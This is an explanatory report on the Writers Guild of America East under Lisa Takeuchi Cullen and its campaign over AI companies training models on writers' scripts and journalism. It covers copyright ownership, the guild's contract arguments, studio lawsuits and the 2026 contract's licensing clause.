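# Lisa Takeuchi Cullen and the Writers Guild of America East on training AI models on writers' work

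## Cullen, the guild and who owns a writer's work

Lisa Takeuchi Cullen is a television writer and former TIME magazine reporter who was president of the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), a labour union, from September 2023 to September 2025. Under her and her successor, Tom Fontana, the guild has said that AI companies steal from writers when they train their models on scripts and journalism without consent or pay. It has pressed film and television studios to sue those companies, bargained with the studios over licences, and argued in court filings and before Congress that copyright law forbids the copying. These efforts are harder because most of the writers concerned do not own the copyright in what they wrote.

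Cullen spent years at TIME before she turned to screenwriting, and she played a key role in the 2023 contract talks with the studios, according to *Behind the Scenes of the Writers Strike*, an interview that Rutgers, her old university, published that October. She ran unopposed for president of the guild, TheWrap reported in *WGA East Officially Elects Lisa Takeuchi Cullen as President*. She succeeded Michael Winship and became the first person of colour and the third woman to hold the post, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *Lisa Takeuchi Cullen makes history as president of WGA East* (2023).

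Cullen almost certainly handed the presidency directly to Fontana in September 2025. WGA East's *2025 WGAE Council Elections Results* (2025) announced Fontana's election on 18 September, to a two-year term whose first full day was 19 September. The announcement does not mention Cullen, but a Getty Images caption identifies her as president in February 2025. Fontana wrote and produced *Homicide: Life on the Street* and *Oz*, among other series listed on WGA East's *Council* page.

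The WGAE has a larger sister union, the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW). Cullen explained in WNYC's *The WGA Strike at One Month*, a June 2023 radio interview, that film and television writers who live east of the Mississippi River belong to the WGAE and those who live west of it belong to the WGAW. The two unions, together called the WGA, bargain jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Their collective contract is the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), and the relevant versions are from 2023 and 2026.

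Many WGAE members work outside Hollywood. The guild has more than 7,500 members in film, television, broadcast news, podcasts and online media. According to WGA East, the 2025 election had 4,363 eligible voters in film, television and streaming, 1,966 in online media and 1,251 in broadcast, cable and streaming news. The last two groups make up about 42% of eligible voters, and a complaint about screenplays alone would leave them out.

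The MBA leaves them out too. Cullen told WNYC that about 2,000 of the guild's members, then just over 6,000 in total, worked under the contract that the strike was about. Digital newsrooms have their own contracts, and the guild says on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that it has won AI protections in several of them. TVNewsCheck reported that more than 1,000 members, including Fontana, also signed a petition asking digital media companies to work with their journalists on AI safeguards. The limited reach of the guild's best-known bargaining tool helps to explain why the guild also turns to courts and legislators.

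### What training does with a text

A language model is a program that predicts text, and training improves its predictions. A company building one first collects an enormous amount of writing, such as web pages, books, news archives and subtitle files. Software removes duplicates and junk, then splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

The model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. Suppose a courtroom script contains the line "The jury has reached a verdict." The model receives everything up to and including "a" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives "verdict" a probability of 2%, the software scores the error as the negative natural logarithm of 0.02, which is about 3.9. At a probability of 90%, the score would be about 0.1. The software then calculates whether a tiny increase in each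 of the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, would raise or lower the score, and adjusts them all slightly to make "verdict" more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned spelling, grammar, many facts, and roughly how courtroom scenes tend to go.

Training a model on a script requires copying it. Downloading the script puts a copy on the company's servers, and cleaning it and cutting it up produces more copies. US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so an infringement claim can rest on those copies alone, even if the finished model never outputs a line of the script.

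The model stores numbers adjusted during training, not the screenplays themselves. It can still sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in its training data, and lawyers disagree about whether the numbers are also a copy. There is no easy way to remove one script's influence from those numbers, so if a writer learns of the copying after the model's release, refusing permission has lost most of its practical value.

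### Who owns a script

Under US law, a text is a "work made for hire" if an employee writes it as part of the job. A text commissioned by a company can also qualify if it is for one of a short list of uses, which includes films and other audiovisual works, and both sides sign an agreement calling it a work made for hire. In either case, the law treats the employer or commissioning company as the author from the start.

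Most studio scripts fit this description. The screenwriter John August, speaking for the WGAW, told the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 that WGA writers do not hold the copyright in their scripts because the studios that employ them do. Staff journalists are usually in the same position, since their publisher pays them to write articles. Freelance reporters and novelists generally start out owning their work, though they may sign it away. The same writer can therefore own some of their work but not the rest. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, described Cullen in a biography as a television writer, author and journalist. Of those three occupations, only writing books normally leaves the copyright with the writer.

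In exchange, screenwriters can bargain collectively as employees, whereas independent copyright owners would struggle to do so under US competition law. August pointed to the contractual rights the union had won over the decades and called copyright important but "not the end of the story". The contractual rights that matter most in the dispute over training are separated rights and residuals.

Separated rights are rights in original material that the MBA reserves to certain writers even though the studio owns the copyright. A typical example is the right to turn a film's story into a novel or a stage play. These rights belong to writers who originate a story or a series, so someone who writes an episode of an established drama usually doesn't have them.

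In a letter to the studios in December 2024, the WGA claimed that these writers also keep the right to use their works to train AI systems, according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*. The argument depends on how broadly a clause about "all other rights" is read, since separated rights are decades older than generative AI. Even if the WGA is right, only the originators benefit, which leaves out many working writers.

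Residuals are payments to writers when a film or programme is reused after its first release. Cullen gave Rutgers the example of a *Law & Order* episode that a broadcaster shows overseas or a cable network repeats, for which the writer gets a cheque in the post some months later. Training does not fit this pattern very well, because a company that trains a model on a script reuses the writing without showing the programme. A formula for reruns offers no obvious way to price that use.

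Writers had already faced a similar problem with streaming. Cullen told WNYC that the 2007–08 strike won the union jurisdiction over what people then called the internet, before anyone knew what streaming would become. The payment formula proved far from adequate. The guilds and studios put off the problem in 2020 because of the pandemic, and by 2023 writers were receiving cheques for pennies. Cullen described the 2023 strike as an attempt to recover lost ground. The episode shows that writers can lose money by waiting until a new use of their work is normal before settling the price, though Cullen was not talking about AI there.

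### Fair use, and the trouble with winning

Even a copyright owner can lose a case about training, because US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges decide the question case by case on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- the amount and importance of the portion that the copier took;
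- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

In a fair use case, the nature of the work helps screenplays more than news articles, because courts protect fiction more strongly than factual writing. That matters to a union with so many journalists. Training normally copies the whole text, which counts against the AI company, although courts have sometimes excused copying entire works when the purpose was different enough from the original.

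Most of the argument is about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. AI companies say that extracting patterns from a script is a new kind of use, and that nobody skips a film because a model has processed its dialogue. Their opponents answer that the models produce writing that competes with the original writers, and that unlicensed copying costs owners money because companies already pay for training licences. The WGAE sides with the opponents and, by its own account, joined a court filing in November 2025 that argued their position.

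Even if the opponents win, copyright law lets the owner of the relevant right sue, and for most scripts that is the studio. The studio can decide not to sue, or it can sell the AI company a licence, which makes the copying lawful. The screenwriter may still object, but would then have no complaint under copyright law and no right under it to a share of the fee. Staff reporters are in much the same position when their newspaper or website licenses its archive. So when the guild calls training "theft" of writers' work, it is making a claim about who deserves to be asked and paid, which is broader than the infringement claim a court could hear.

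At a Copyright Office session on AI during the 2023 strike, August helped present the guild's position that copyright exists to protect authors from appropriation, and that policymakers should remember the human authors as well as the corporations that employ them. This is a strong account of why copyright exists, but a weaker account of current law, under which the corporation is the author of a work made for hire. If the union wants the money and the decision to reach its members, it needs the studios to act for them, a contract that gives them a share, or a change in the law.

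### What Cullen has said about AI

Cullen's public remarks on AI began with the strike and are mostly about jobs. In the summer of 2023, while she was still a vice president of the guild, she discussed AI on a labour programme, which repeated the interview that December. The summary in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *Best of 2023* (2023), which is not a transcript, says she warned that studios planned to use AI-developed scripts, and AI images of actors, without paying a human for the work. It adds that such work might count as plagiarism and would probably lack diversity. The worry about plagiarism is close to a complaint about training, since AI output can only plagiarise work that someone has fed into the model, but the summary doesn't develop the point.

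In her statement on becoming president that September, quoted by TheWrap, Cullen promised to keep fighting for screenwriters "as well as journalists and podcasters", and for pay that matched the value of their work. The statement did not mention AI.

Cullen was more specific after the strike, in a podcast interview from 19 October 2023, Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *The Writers Strike* (2023). She said the new contract established that "a writer has to be a human." Before the talks, by her account, studios had wanted to generate a bad script with AI, then hire a screenwriter to make it fit to produce and pay only the lower rate for a revision. The contract prevented this. In the abridged transcript that Rutgers published, she discusses AI output and who gets paid for fixing it, but not the use of writers' work to train models. On training, the 2023 MBA only reserved the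 WGA's right to object.

Cullen made her one clear statement connected with training data on 9 April 2024, after Adam Schiff, then a US representative, introduced a bill to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training sets. In a press release from Schiff's office, which the Directors Guild of America (2024) reprinted, she called for enforceable regulations to stop companies from bringing in AI "in the shadows, without people's consent or knowledge." She supported disclosure and treated consent as something companies owe people. She did not, in this comment, call training theft, ask for payment or take a position on fair use.

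Later that month, according to WGA East, she and the guild's director of communications and policy joined a White House roundtable on AI and workers' rights with the acting labour secretary, Julie Su, other senior officials, several unions and leading technology companies. This was probably the 30 April meeting that a Communications Workers of America press release, CWA (2024), described as a discussion of best practices for bringing AI into the workplace. Neither union reports what Cullen said there.

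The guild's council set up an AI Task Force with members from all three sectors. It meets monthly to follow how AI is affecting their professions and consider what the union could do in response. The guild's AI page doesn't give the task force's launch date, but it includes a recruiting line with Cullen's guild email address: "Do you belong in our AI brain trust?" The line was still there after her term ended, on a page WGA East had updated with events from late November 2025. Larry J. Cohen, a television writer on the council, co-chairs the task force. He moderated a panel on the technology's limitations and legal risks, which the guild advertised in its *Discussing Artificial Intelligence*.

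Cullen attended the Writers Guild Awards in New York on 15 February 2025 as president, but no speech of hers from that evening appears to have been published. In December 2024, the WGAW's board and the WGAE's council had jointly issued a letter to the studios that made the union's accusation of theft much more bluntly than she had.

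## The demand that studios sue AI companies

On 18 November 2024 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's article about a data set of film and television dialogue that companies including Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg had used to train AI models. Reisner had downloaded the data set and found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, according to an extract in beSpacific's *There’s No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*. Just over three weeks later, the WGA cited the article in a letter urging seven studios to sue.

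The dialogue came from OpenSubtitles.org, a website where people upload subtitle files. August explained in *Scriptnotes, Episode 669* (2025), from the screenwriting podcast he hosts with Craig Mazin, that uploaders take the subtitles from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and internet streams, sometimes with software that reads the words off the screen. A subtitle file transcribes what the actors said, including any lines they changed, and leaves out scene descriptions and anything the production cut. The article therefore showed that companies had trained on screenwriters' dialogue, but not that they had obtained the screenplays. This may not matter much for copyright, since dialogue is a large part of what a screenwriter writes. August thought the dialogue was especially useful for training because it consists of people talking to each other, without the rest of the script page.

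The data set covered all the Best Picture nominees from 1950 to 2016, the complete runs of *The Wire*, *The Sopranos* and *Breaking Bad*, and more than 600 episodes of *The Simpsons*, according to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*. Some other outlets misreported the details. TheWrap mentioned only the Best Picture winners. In The Ankler's *AI Stole My Scripts* (2024), a podcast host spoke of almost 140,000 scripts by television writers, but that figure includes films as well as television episodes, and the data set contained subtitles rather than scripts.

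### The argument from the contract

The WGA sent its letter on 11 December 2024 to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, according to Screen Daily. The guild accused tech companies of "wholesale theft" and of trying to sell the stolen work back to the studios as expensive AI services. The letter also accused the studios of doing nothing about the theft, after decades of fighting piracy.

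The guild also claimed that the studios had a contractual duty to act. Its argument ran as follows:

1. Under Article 16.B of the MBA, certain writers of original works have separated rights, and they keep all the rights that the contract does not give to the studio.
2. The rights they keep include the right to use their works to train AI systems.
3. Under Article 50, the studios hold these writers' rights "in trust".
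4. Someone who holds rights in trust must protect them, so the studios have to act against unauthorised training.

Both articles are in the Writers Guild of America's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2020). The 2023 contract kept the 2020 provisions except where it amended them, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) likewise keeps the 2023 provisions except where it amends them.

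The guild has a reasonable case that training is one of the rights writers keep. Article 16.B gives the studio certain television rights and leaves the writer with all others "not expressly referred to" there. It lists some of the writer's rights, including those for stage plays, feature films, books, merchandise and radio, but the list is not exhaustive. The article does not mention training, so on a literal reading the writer keeps that right.

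A studio could reply that all the listed rights involve selling the story or its characters in another form, and that extracting statistical patterns from dialogue is different. It could also point out that OpenSubtitles copied the finished programme, which the contract lets the studio exploit forever. The guild can answer the second point by citing Article 50, which creates the trust for cases where the copyright in a programme also covers the script. No court or arbitrator appears to have decided who is right.

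If the guild is right, the studios also could not sell an AI company a complete training licence for these scripts, because the writers would own some of the rights. A writer could license the training rights, but for roughly the first four years after delivering the script, the writer would have to offer the studio the same terms first. The studio would have seven working days to match them.

The guild's case is much weaker on the duty to sue. A trustee usually has to take reasonable steps to protect property held for someone else, which can include going to court. But the terms of a trust can limit that duty, and under Article 50 the writer brings any lawsuit over the writer's reserved rights. The studio agrees to join if the writer's lawyer advises that it needs to be a party and the writer promises to cover its losses. Even then, a studio's refusal breaches the contract only if it deprives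 the writer of the chance to pursue the case.

The guild told the studios that the MBA "expressly requires the studios to defend their copyrights on behalf of writers." Article 50 has no such sentence. Its closest provisions are the promise to join a writer's lawsuit and a promise by both sides not to let the material fall into the public domain.

Article 50 also gives writers an option that the guild didn't mention in its letter. The studio agrees to sign over the reserved rights in the copyright to the writer through a quitclaim, which transfers whatever rights the signer has without guaranteeing that there are any. The writer could then try to sue an AI company directly, and a judge might have to decide whether the reserved rights cover training. This would fit the contract better than demanding that the studio sue, but the writer would have to pay for the lawsuit, possibly against Apple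 or Meta.

Article 50 also applies only to television. Film writers can have separated rights under a different part of the contract, but according to the Writers Guild of America East's *Separated Rights* page, the specific rights differ between film and television. So the trust argument does not cover the guild's journalists or the dialogue from more than 53,000 films in the data set. In its account of the contract, the guild referred to "certain writers of original works", but it asked the studios to sue over any of its members' works.

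### A creator and a staff writer

Suppose a writer sells a studio an original story and a script for the first episode of a drama. The series runs for 60 episodes, all of which end up in a training data set. As the creator of the series, the writer has separated rights in the original material. If those rights cover training, the studio holds them in trust for the creator, who can sue and ask the studio to join the suit. If someone else had written the first script from the creator's story, the creator would still have the reserved rights in that script.

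The claim is weaker for episodes after the first. For an established series, Article 16.B gives the studio all rights "of any nature or description whatsoever" in the material, including later episodes the creator wrote. The creator could argue that those episodes reuse the original characters and premise, but a claim over the dialogue would be strongest for the first episode and doubtful for the other 59.

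A staff writer who writes episode 40 of the same series has no reserved rights in the script, so the studio has nothing to hold in trust. The studio owes the writer extra payments for certain uses listed in the contract, but it can otherwise use the material in any medium. It can sue an AI company, sell it a licence or ignore it, and the staff writer has no say under either article. An episode of *Law & Order*, Cullen's example of how residuals work, would normally be in this category.

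### Silent studios and sceptical screenwriters

Representatives of the seven studios at first declined to comment or did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI*. Some studios were in talks with AI developers at the time. Lionsgate, which did not receive the letter, had announced a partnership in September 2024 with the AI company Runway, which would build it a model for tasks such as storyboarding. The industry was also unsure how much a studio's library was worth as training data. A studio that hoped to sell its library to an AI company, or to buy that company's tools, had reason to hold off on suing.

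August and Mazin discussed possible legal action in a Scriptnotes episode recorded the day after Thanksgiving. The guild had not yet sent its letter, so their doubts were about legal action in general and not the guild's contract argument. August's scepticism is more notable because he had represented the WGAW on AI before federal agencies.

Mazin said that writers who complained of theft had already sold the property in question, and that any compensation would have to come through the studios. He doubted that all of the studios cared. He suggested that Apple's few programmes mattered much less to it than its technology business, and that Amazon might welcome a way to replace writers. Amazon was later one of the letter's seven recipients. Apple was not, although it also makes films and series and The Atlantic had named it as a user of the data set.

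August expected a lawsuit over feeding scripts into a model to fail, and he thought a studio would need to show that the model's output was the problem. Judges have since issued mixed rulings on training in cases brought by authors and publishers. Mazin agreed that output was the better target, but he thought the technology would move faster than any court. He also wondered when it would become easier for Google to buy Disney than to fight it.

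August also doubted that winning would help much. If everything WGA writers had written were removed from the models, he said, "A slightly worse AI would still eat your job." Mazin guessed that it might delay that a little, and August suggested a month. August asked listeners to imagine learning that none of their work was in the training data. Both men thought writers would be just as upset, which they took as a sign that the real fear was losing work. August called the training dispute "a dumb hill to die on" and wanted the union to defend the limits on AI that it had already won in its contract.

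This is a good argument against expecting lawsuits to save screenwriting jobs. It is a weaker one against asking for money, because people can deserve payment for a contribution even if the buyer could have managed without it. August had also said that a guild lawsuit would waste a lot of money. The letter avoided that problem because it cost the guild almost nothing and the studios would pay for any litigation.

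### What the studios did

In June 2025, six months after the letter, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a company whose software generates images from written requests. The studios called the company a "bottomless pit of plagiarism", according to Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025). Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit in September over characters including Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. The court combined the two cases in November and asked the parties to try mediation.

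The studios' complaints focus on what Midjourney produces, such as convincing copies of characters and settings from Star Wars and Marvel films. Midjourney replied that its software learns patterns and techniques from existing work, as an artist does, and that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. It added that the studios were among those users. Fair use is one of its defences, as JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations* reported.

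The case was still going in October 2026, and both sides' proposed timetables would take it well into 2027, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over its training data. The company has to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A named person must also swear that the company has left nothing out. The studios have emphasised output, but they are also examining the training, with access that a writer reading about OpenSubtitles in a magazine could not get.

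Midjourney also tried to narrow the case in July 2026 by asking the judge to rule against the studios' claim that it is liable for contributing to infringement by others. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from that March, which limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios say the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors listed the request as undecided in mid-October. Even if the judge grants it, the studios can still pursue their claim that Midjourney itself infringed their copyrights.

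Suing can also require studios to disclose their own use of AI. In June 2026 the magistrate judge ordered the studios suing Midjourney to produce some data on their AI use but rejected the company's broader requests, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* (Moon, 2026) reported that Midjourney was still asking the court for information about the studios' AI use in July. Studios that are experimenting with AI may not want a court to examine that work.

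The three companies have also sued MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the video generator Hailuo AI. On 22 May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringed their copyrights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The ruling did not decide who should win.

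In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of copying Disney works to train its models and of generating images of Disney characters. The letter did not start a court case. Disney sent it a day before announcing a licensing deal with OpenAI, so the company seems to have objected more to unpaid use than to AI itself.

The lawsuits differ considerably from what the guild asked for. They are about images and video of famous characters, while the guild had complained about the use of dialogue to train language models. Neither Midjourney nor MiniMax was among the six companies named in the extract from The Atlantic's article. Of the seven companies that received the letter, only three brought the two lawsuits, and Amazon, Netflix, Paramount and Sony did not. The studios are also suing as copyright owners to protect their own property, and nothing in Article 16.B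 or Article 50 entitles the staff writer of episode 40 to a share of any damages they win.

The guild's letter might have added to the pressure on the studios, but the timing alone can't show that it caused the lawsuits. Disney had an obvious reason to sue even without the guild, because image generators could produce a convincing Darth Vader on request. The studios' choice of targets suggests that this mattered more than the letter. In an article in Written By, the WGAW's magazine, the union says it "confronted" the chief executives because the companies own the copyright, but it does not report any reply.

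The guild could have tested its argument by filing a grievance, a formal complaint under the MBA that can lead to a binding decision by an arbitrator. No grievance appears in Written By or the press coverage of the letter, although the guild may have raised the matter privately. It had met every major studio about AI, as the 2023 contract required. The wording of Article 50 would have made a grievance risky. An arbitrator who rejected the guild's argument might have found that writers had no right over training, which would have made it easier for studios to sell licences without asking them. The 2023 contract was due to expire on 1 May 2026, which gave the guild a chance to bargain for clearer terms instead.

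## Bargaining over licences and pay

The contract that ended the 2023 strike did not stop studios from training AI models on scripts they owned. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had said it was too early to deal with AI and wanted to wait until 2026. They accepted limits on AI-written scripts and agreed to regular meetings about AI, but the two sides left the dispute over training to the courts.

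The guild reserved the right to argue that the MBA or other law prohibits training on writers' material. It can make that argument on behalf of any writer, according to the Authors Guild, which mainly represents book authors. Without the reservation, a studio might say that the union had bargained over AI, won some limits and given up the rest. But the reservation doesn't itself prohibit anything, and the studios reserved their rights too. If a studio had trained a model on its scripts, the guild could have argued that this was prohibited, but it would have had no clear rule to enforce.

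### Disney's licence to OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, exactly a year after the guild's letter to the studios, Disney announced a three-year deal with OpenAI. It would let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney said the licence covered animated, masked and creature characters and their costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but no actor's likeness or voice. The company also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to stream some of the videos on Disney+.

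Robert Iger, Disney's chief executive, said the company's deal with OpenAI respected creators and did not threaten them, partly because it included a licence fee, Fortune (2025) reported. The fee may not have been in cash, since OpenAI was to pay entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

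The WGAE's council and the WGAW's board wrote to their members the same day. They said that OpenAI and other companies had stolen the studios' libraries to train their systems, and that Disney's deal with OpenAI "appears to sanction its theft of our work." The guild promised to meet Disney and ask to what extent the videos would use its members' writing, according to WGA East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025). The extent was unclear because the writers of Disney's animated films often work outside the MBA.

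"Sanction" fairly described the deal's likely effect, if not its terms. Permission to generate Darth Vader in future does not excuse past training on scripts, and Disney's announcement did not mention training. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reported that the agreement let OpenAI train Sora to depict the characters, but the companies never disclosed the full terms, as the law firm Bird Marella (2026) noted. Still, Disney had a stake in OpenAI and was licensing characters to it, so it had little reason to bring the lawsuit the guild had been asking for.

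Disney and OpenAI's partnership lasted less than four months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their deal. Disney told TheWrap that it would continue to work with AI platforms, which suggests that it was still interested in licensing.

### The demand for a share

August co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee with Danielle Sanchez-Witzel. Earlier that March, with contract talks approaching, he described the guild's position in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, which The A.V. Club quoted in *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He said the 2023 protections had held up and the studios were not feeding scripts into AI to replace writers. But he said the studios had to pay writers if they used members' scripts to make AI output possible.

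August compared this to residuals because he saw licensing scripts to an AI company as another way of reusing them. "And so while it's a new technology, it's not a new concept," he said.

August's argument was better for most members than the one in the guild's letter because it did not depend on separated rights. The staff writer of episode 40 could claim a share of a licence fee on the same principle as the creator of the series. His argument also avoided the problem that a payment per rerun doesn't suit training. Some residuals are already a percentage of revenue, and a union can take a percentage of licence revenue in the same way.

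The sums could be small, though. Suppose a studio licensed 20,000 scripts for $40 million. The MBA sets one revenue-based residual, for certain foreign television sales, at 1.2%, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal. At that rate, the writers would share $480,000, or $24 per script. August named no rate in the remarks The A.V. Club quoted, and the guild could have asked for much more than 1.2%. It would also have had to decide whether a famous screenplay should earn more than an obscure one, even though it is hard to measure how much either contributed to a model.

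### What Article 72 requires

The guild got notice and a meeting instead of a payment. The new provision is paragraph G.2 of Article 72, the MBA's article on generative AI, in the memorandum of agreement from WGA (2026). A studio must give the guild written notice only if all of the following are true:

- The studio grants a licence.
- The licence goes to a "non-affiliated third party".
- The licence provides for payment to the studio.
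- The other company may use scripts covered by the MBA to train a generative AI system.
- The public can use that system, and it is commercially available.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

Because the paragraph uses the word "grants", a studio can negotiate a licence in private and tell the guild only after signing it. Even then, the paragraph sets no deadline. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* described a duty to meet the guild if a studio "plans to license" writers' work, which is more generous to the guild than the actual text.

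The payment condition probably includes shares or warrants, since the text uses the word "compensation" rather than "cash". But a studio that let an AI company use its scripts for free would owe no notice. A studio that received discounted AI tools in exchange might claim that it owes no notice either, although a discount is a form of payment.

The clause also applies to "literary material", the MBA's term for scripts and similar writing, and does not mention finished films or programmes. The WGA's summary refers to licences for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but according to the summary, the contract controls if the two differ. This could become a serious dispute, because a company building a video generator wants footage more than screenplays. The guild could argue that an episode contains its script, so a licence to train on the episode also covers the script.

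The AI clause applies to material "covered by this Agreement", and a studio might argue that this excludes scripts written under earlier contracts, which make up most of the studio's library. The memorandum's bonus for popular streaming programmes explicitly applies even if the writer worked under a prior MBA, but the AI clause has no such wording. The guild has a good counterargument that a licensing clause would be nearly useless if it left out the library, but clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute.

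The last two conditions exclude private tools and systems that don't generate anything. The clause wouldn't cover the model that Runway agreed to build for Lionsgate if only Lionsgate could use it. It also wouldn't cover software that just searches or sorts scripts. A commercial chatbot would meet both conditions.

Once a licence meets every condition, the guild can request a meeting to discuss it, "including remuneration, if any". The clause does not specify whose remuneration, but the guild says in its summary that it means money for writers. This is the natural reading because the studio is always paid for a licence under this clause, so "if any" would make no sense if it referred to the studio's fee. The studio can insist on a confidentiality agreement before the meeting. It has to meet and discuss money, but it doesn't have to offer any, and the guild cannot block the licence.

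### Which deals the clause covers

The studio behind the 60-episode drama might license all the scripts to an outside chatbot company for a fee, which is the kind of deal the clause was written for. The guild would receive notice, ask for a meeting and propose a share for the writers. If the studio refused, the guild could enforce nothing further under the clause. The creator could still claim that training is one of the reserved rights, because the 2026 contract keeps the 2023 reservation, but the writer of episode 40 would have no recourse beyond the meeting.

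If the studio trains its own model on the scripts instead, it grants no licence and owes no notice. The guild can raise the model at the meetings the contract allows at least twice a year, which cover the use of generative AI in developing and producing films and programmes. It also keeps its right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce Article 72. Neither the meetings nor the right to information entitles writers to payment. August's demand had included payment when employers themselves used scripts to produce AI output, so on this point the guild got much less than it asked for.

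A licence to an affiliate is also exempt, even if the affiliate sells a chatbot to the public. The exemption matters most at Amazon and Apple, which both develop AI models and have subsidiaries bound by the contract. If Amazon's studio licensed its scripts to Amazon's AI division, the guild would have no right to notice under the clause. The regular meetings might not help either, because a general-purpose chatbot has little to do with making films.

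Disney's deal with OpenAI, which had greatly alarmed the guild, might not have triggered the clause. OpenAI was almost certainly not an affiliate, since a $1 billion stake would have been well under 1% of a company that investors valued at $730 billion. But Disney announced a licence to depict characters, not to train on scripts. Unless the undisclosed terms included training on covered scripts, Disney could have told the guild that it owed no notice.

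The clause is still useful because the guild should hear about a conventional training licence from the studio and can then ask what the scripts sold for. That would give it real prices to use in the next contract talks, although a confidentiality agreement could stop it from quoting them in public. But a studio could also cite the clause as evidence that the union accepted such licences as legitimate, and the guild would have to rely on its reservation of rights to answer.

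### Why there is no rate

People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that the AMPTP did not want to set any payment in this contract because no studio was about to launch a licensing partnership. They said the end of the Disney deal was a factor. OpenAI had dropped Sora 11 days before the date on the agreement, and the guild lost its best example of why writers needed a rate.

The AMPTP's reason isn't very convincing. It is hard to set a fair price for something nobody is selling, but the parties could have agreed on a percentage of whatever a licence eventually earned, which would have cost the studios nothing if there were no licences. Refusing makes more sense if the studios expected to sign some before the contract ended and wanted to keep the money, or at least the choice of whether to share it.

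A more urgent problem for the guild was its health fund, which had lost $122 million in two years. The new contract is expected to bring in at least $321 million. In exchange, the guild accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the deal "fairly light" on AI and said it would make licensing slightly more onerous for the studios.

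The WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or about 90%. They were voting on the whole contract, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI clause. Fontana said the guilds would now enforce the contract and monitor trends in streaming and AI.

If a studio signs a training licence before the contract ends on 1 May 2030, it can keep the whole fee. Writers lost money on streaming while they waited for a better formula, and this time they agreed to wait an extra year.

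### Newsrooms and archive licences

Article 72 does not protect the WGAE's online journalists, who depend on their contracts with each publisher. The WGAE calls the AI protections in several of these contracts "strong", but its AI page does not quote them. Readers can't tell from the page whether any newsroom's journalists are entitled to notice of a licence or a share of the fee.

The members' October 2023 petition on AI was mostly about the use of AI tools at work, not licences or pay. The signatories, who worked at CBS News, HuffPost, The Intercept, CNET and many other outlets, wanted a say in decisions about those tools, according to WGA East's *1000+ WGAE Members Demand AI Protections for Journalists* (2023). A publisher could give them that say and still sell its archive without asking them.

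Vox Media, the publisher of The Verge and New York magazine, licensed its archive to OpenAI in May 2024. Its WGAE-represented staff said the company had told them about the deal without warning and that they had serious concerns. Even a right to notice like the one in Article 72 would have been an improvement, though the guild would have to win it from each publisher separately.

### Software to keep scripts out of training data

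In October 2026 the WGAE announced a partnership with Cloak, whose software aims to scramble a document so that most AI models can't read it but people still can. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that members get it free, and non-members who register a script with the guild can add it for $10. Writers can send protected copies to agents, producers and potential buyers. Fontana said members could send out their work without worrying that it would end up training AI models.

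The strong assurances about Cloak in Phillips's report come from the guild that is distributing it, not from an independent tester. Anyone who can read a script can photograph the pages or retype them, and many AI models can read text in images. A useful test would have to include those methods, and someone would need to repeat it as models improved.

If Cloak works, it would be most useful for a script that a writer has finished but not yet sold. The writer usually still owns the copyright at that stage, and few people have a copy. Cloak can't protect the dialogue once a studio has released the programme, because anyone can then upload the subtitles.

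## The copyright argument in court and in Congress

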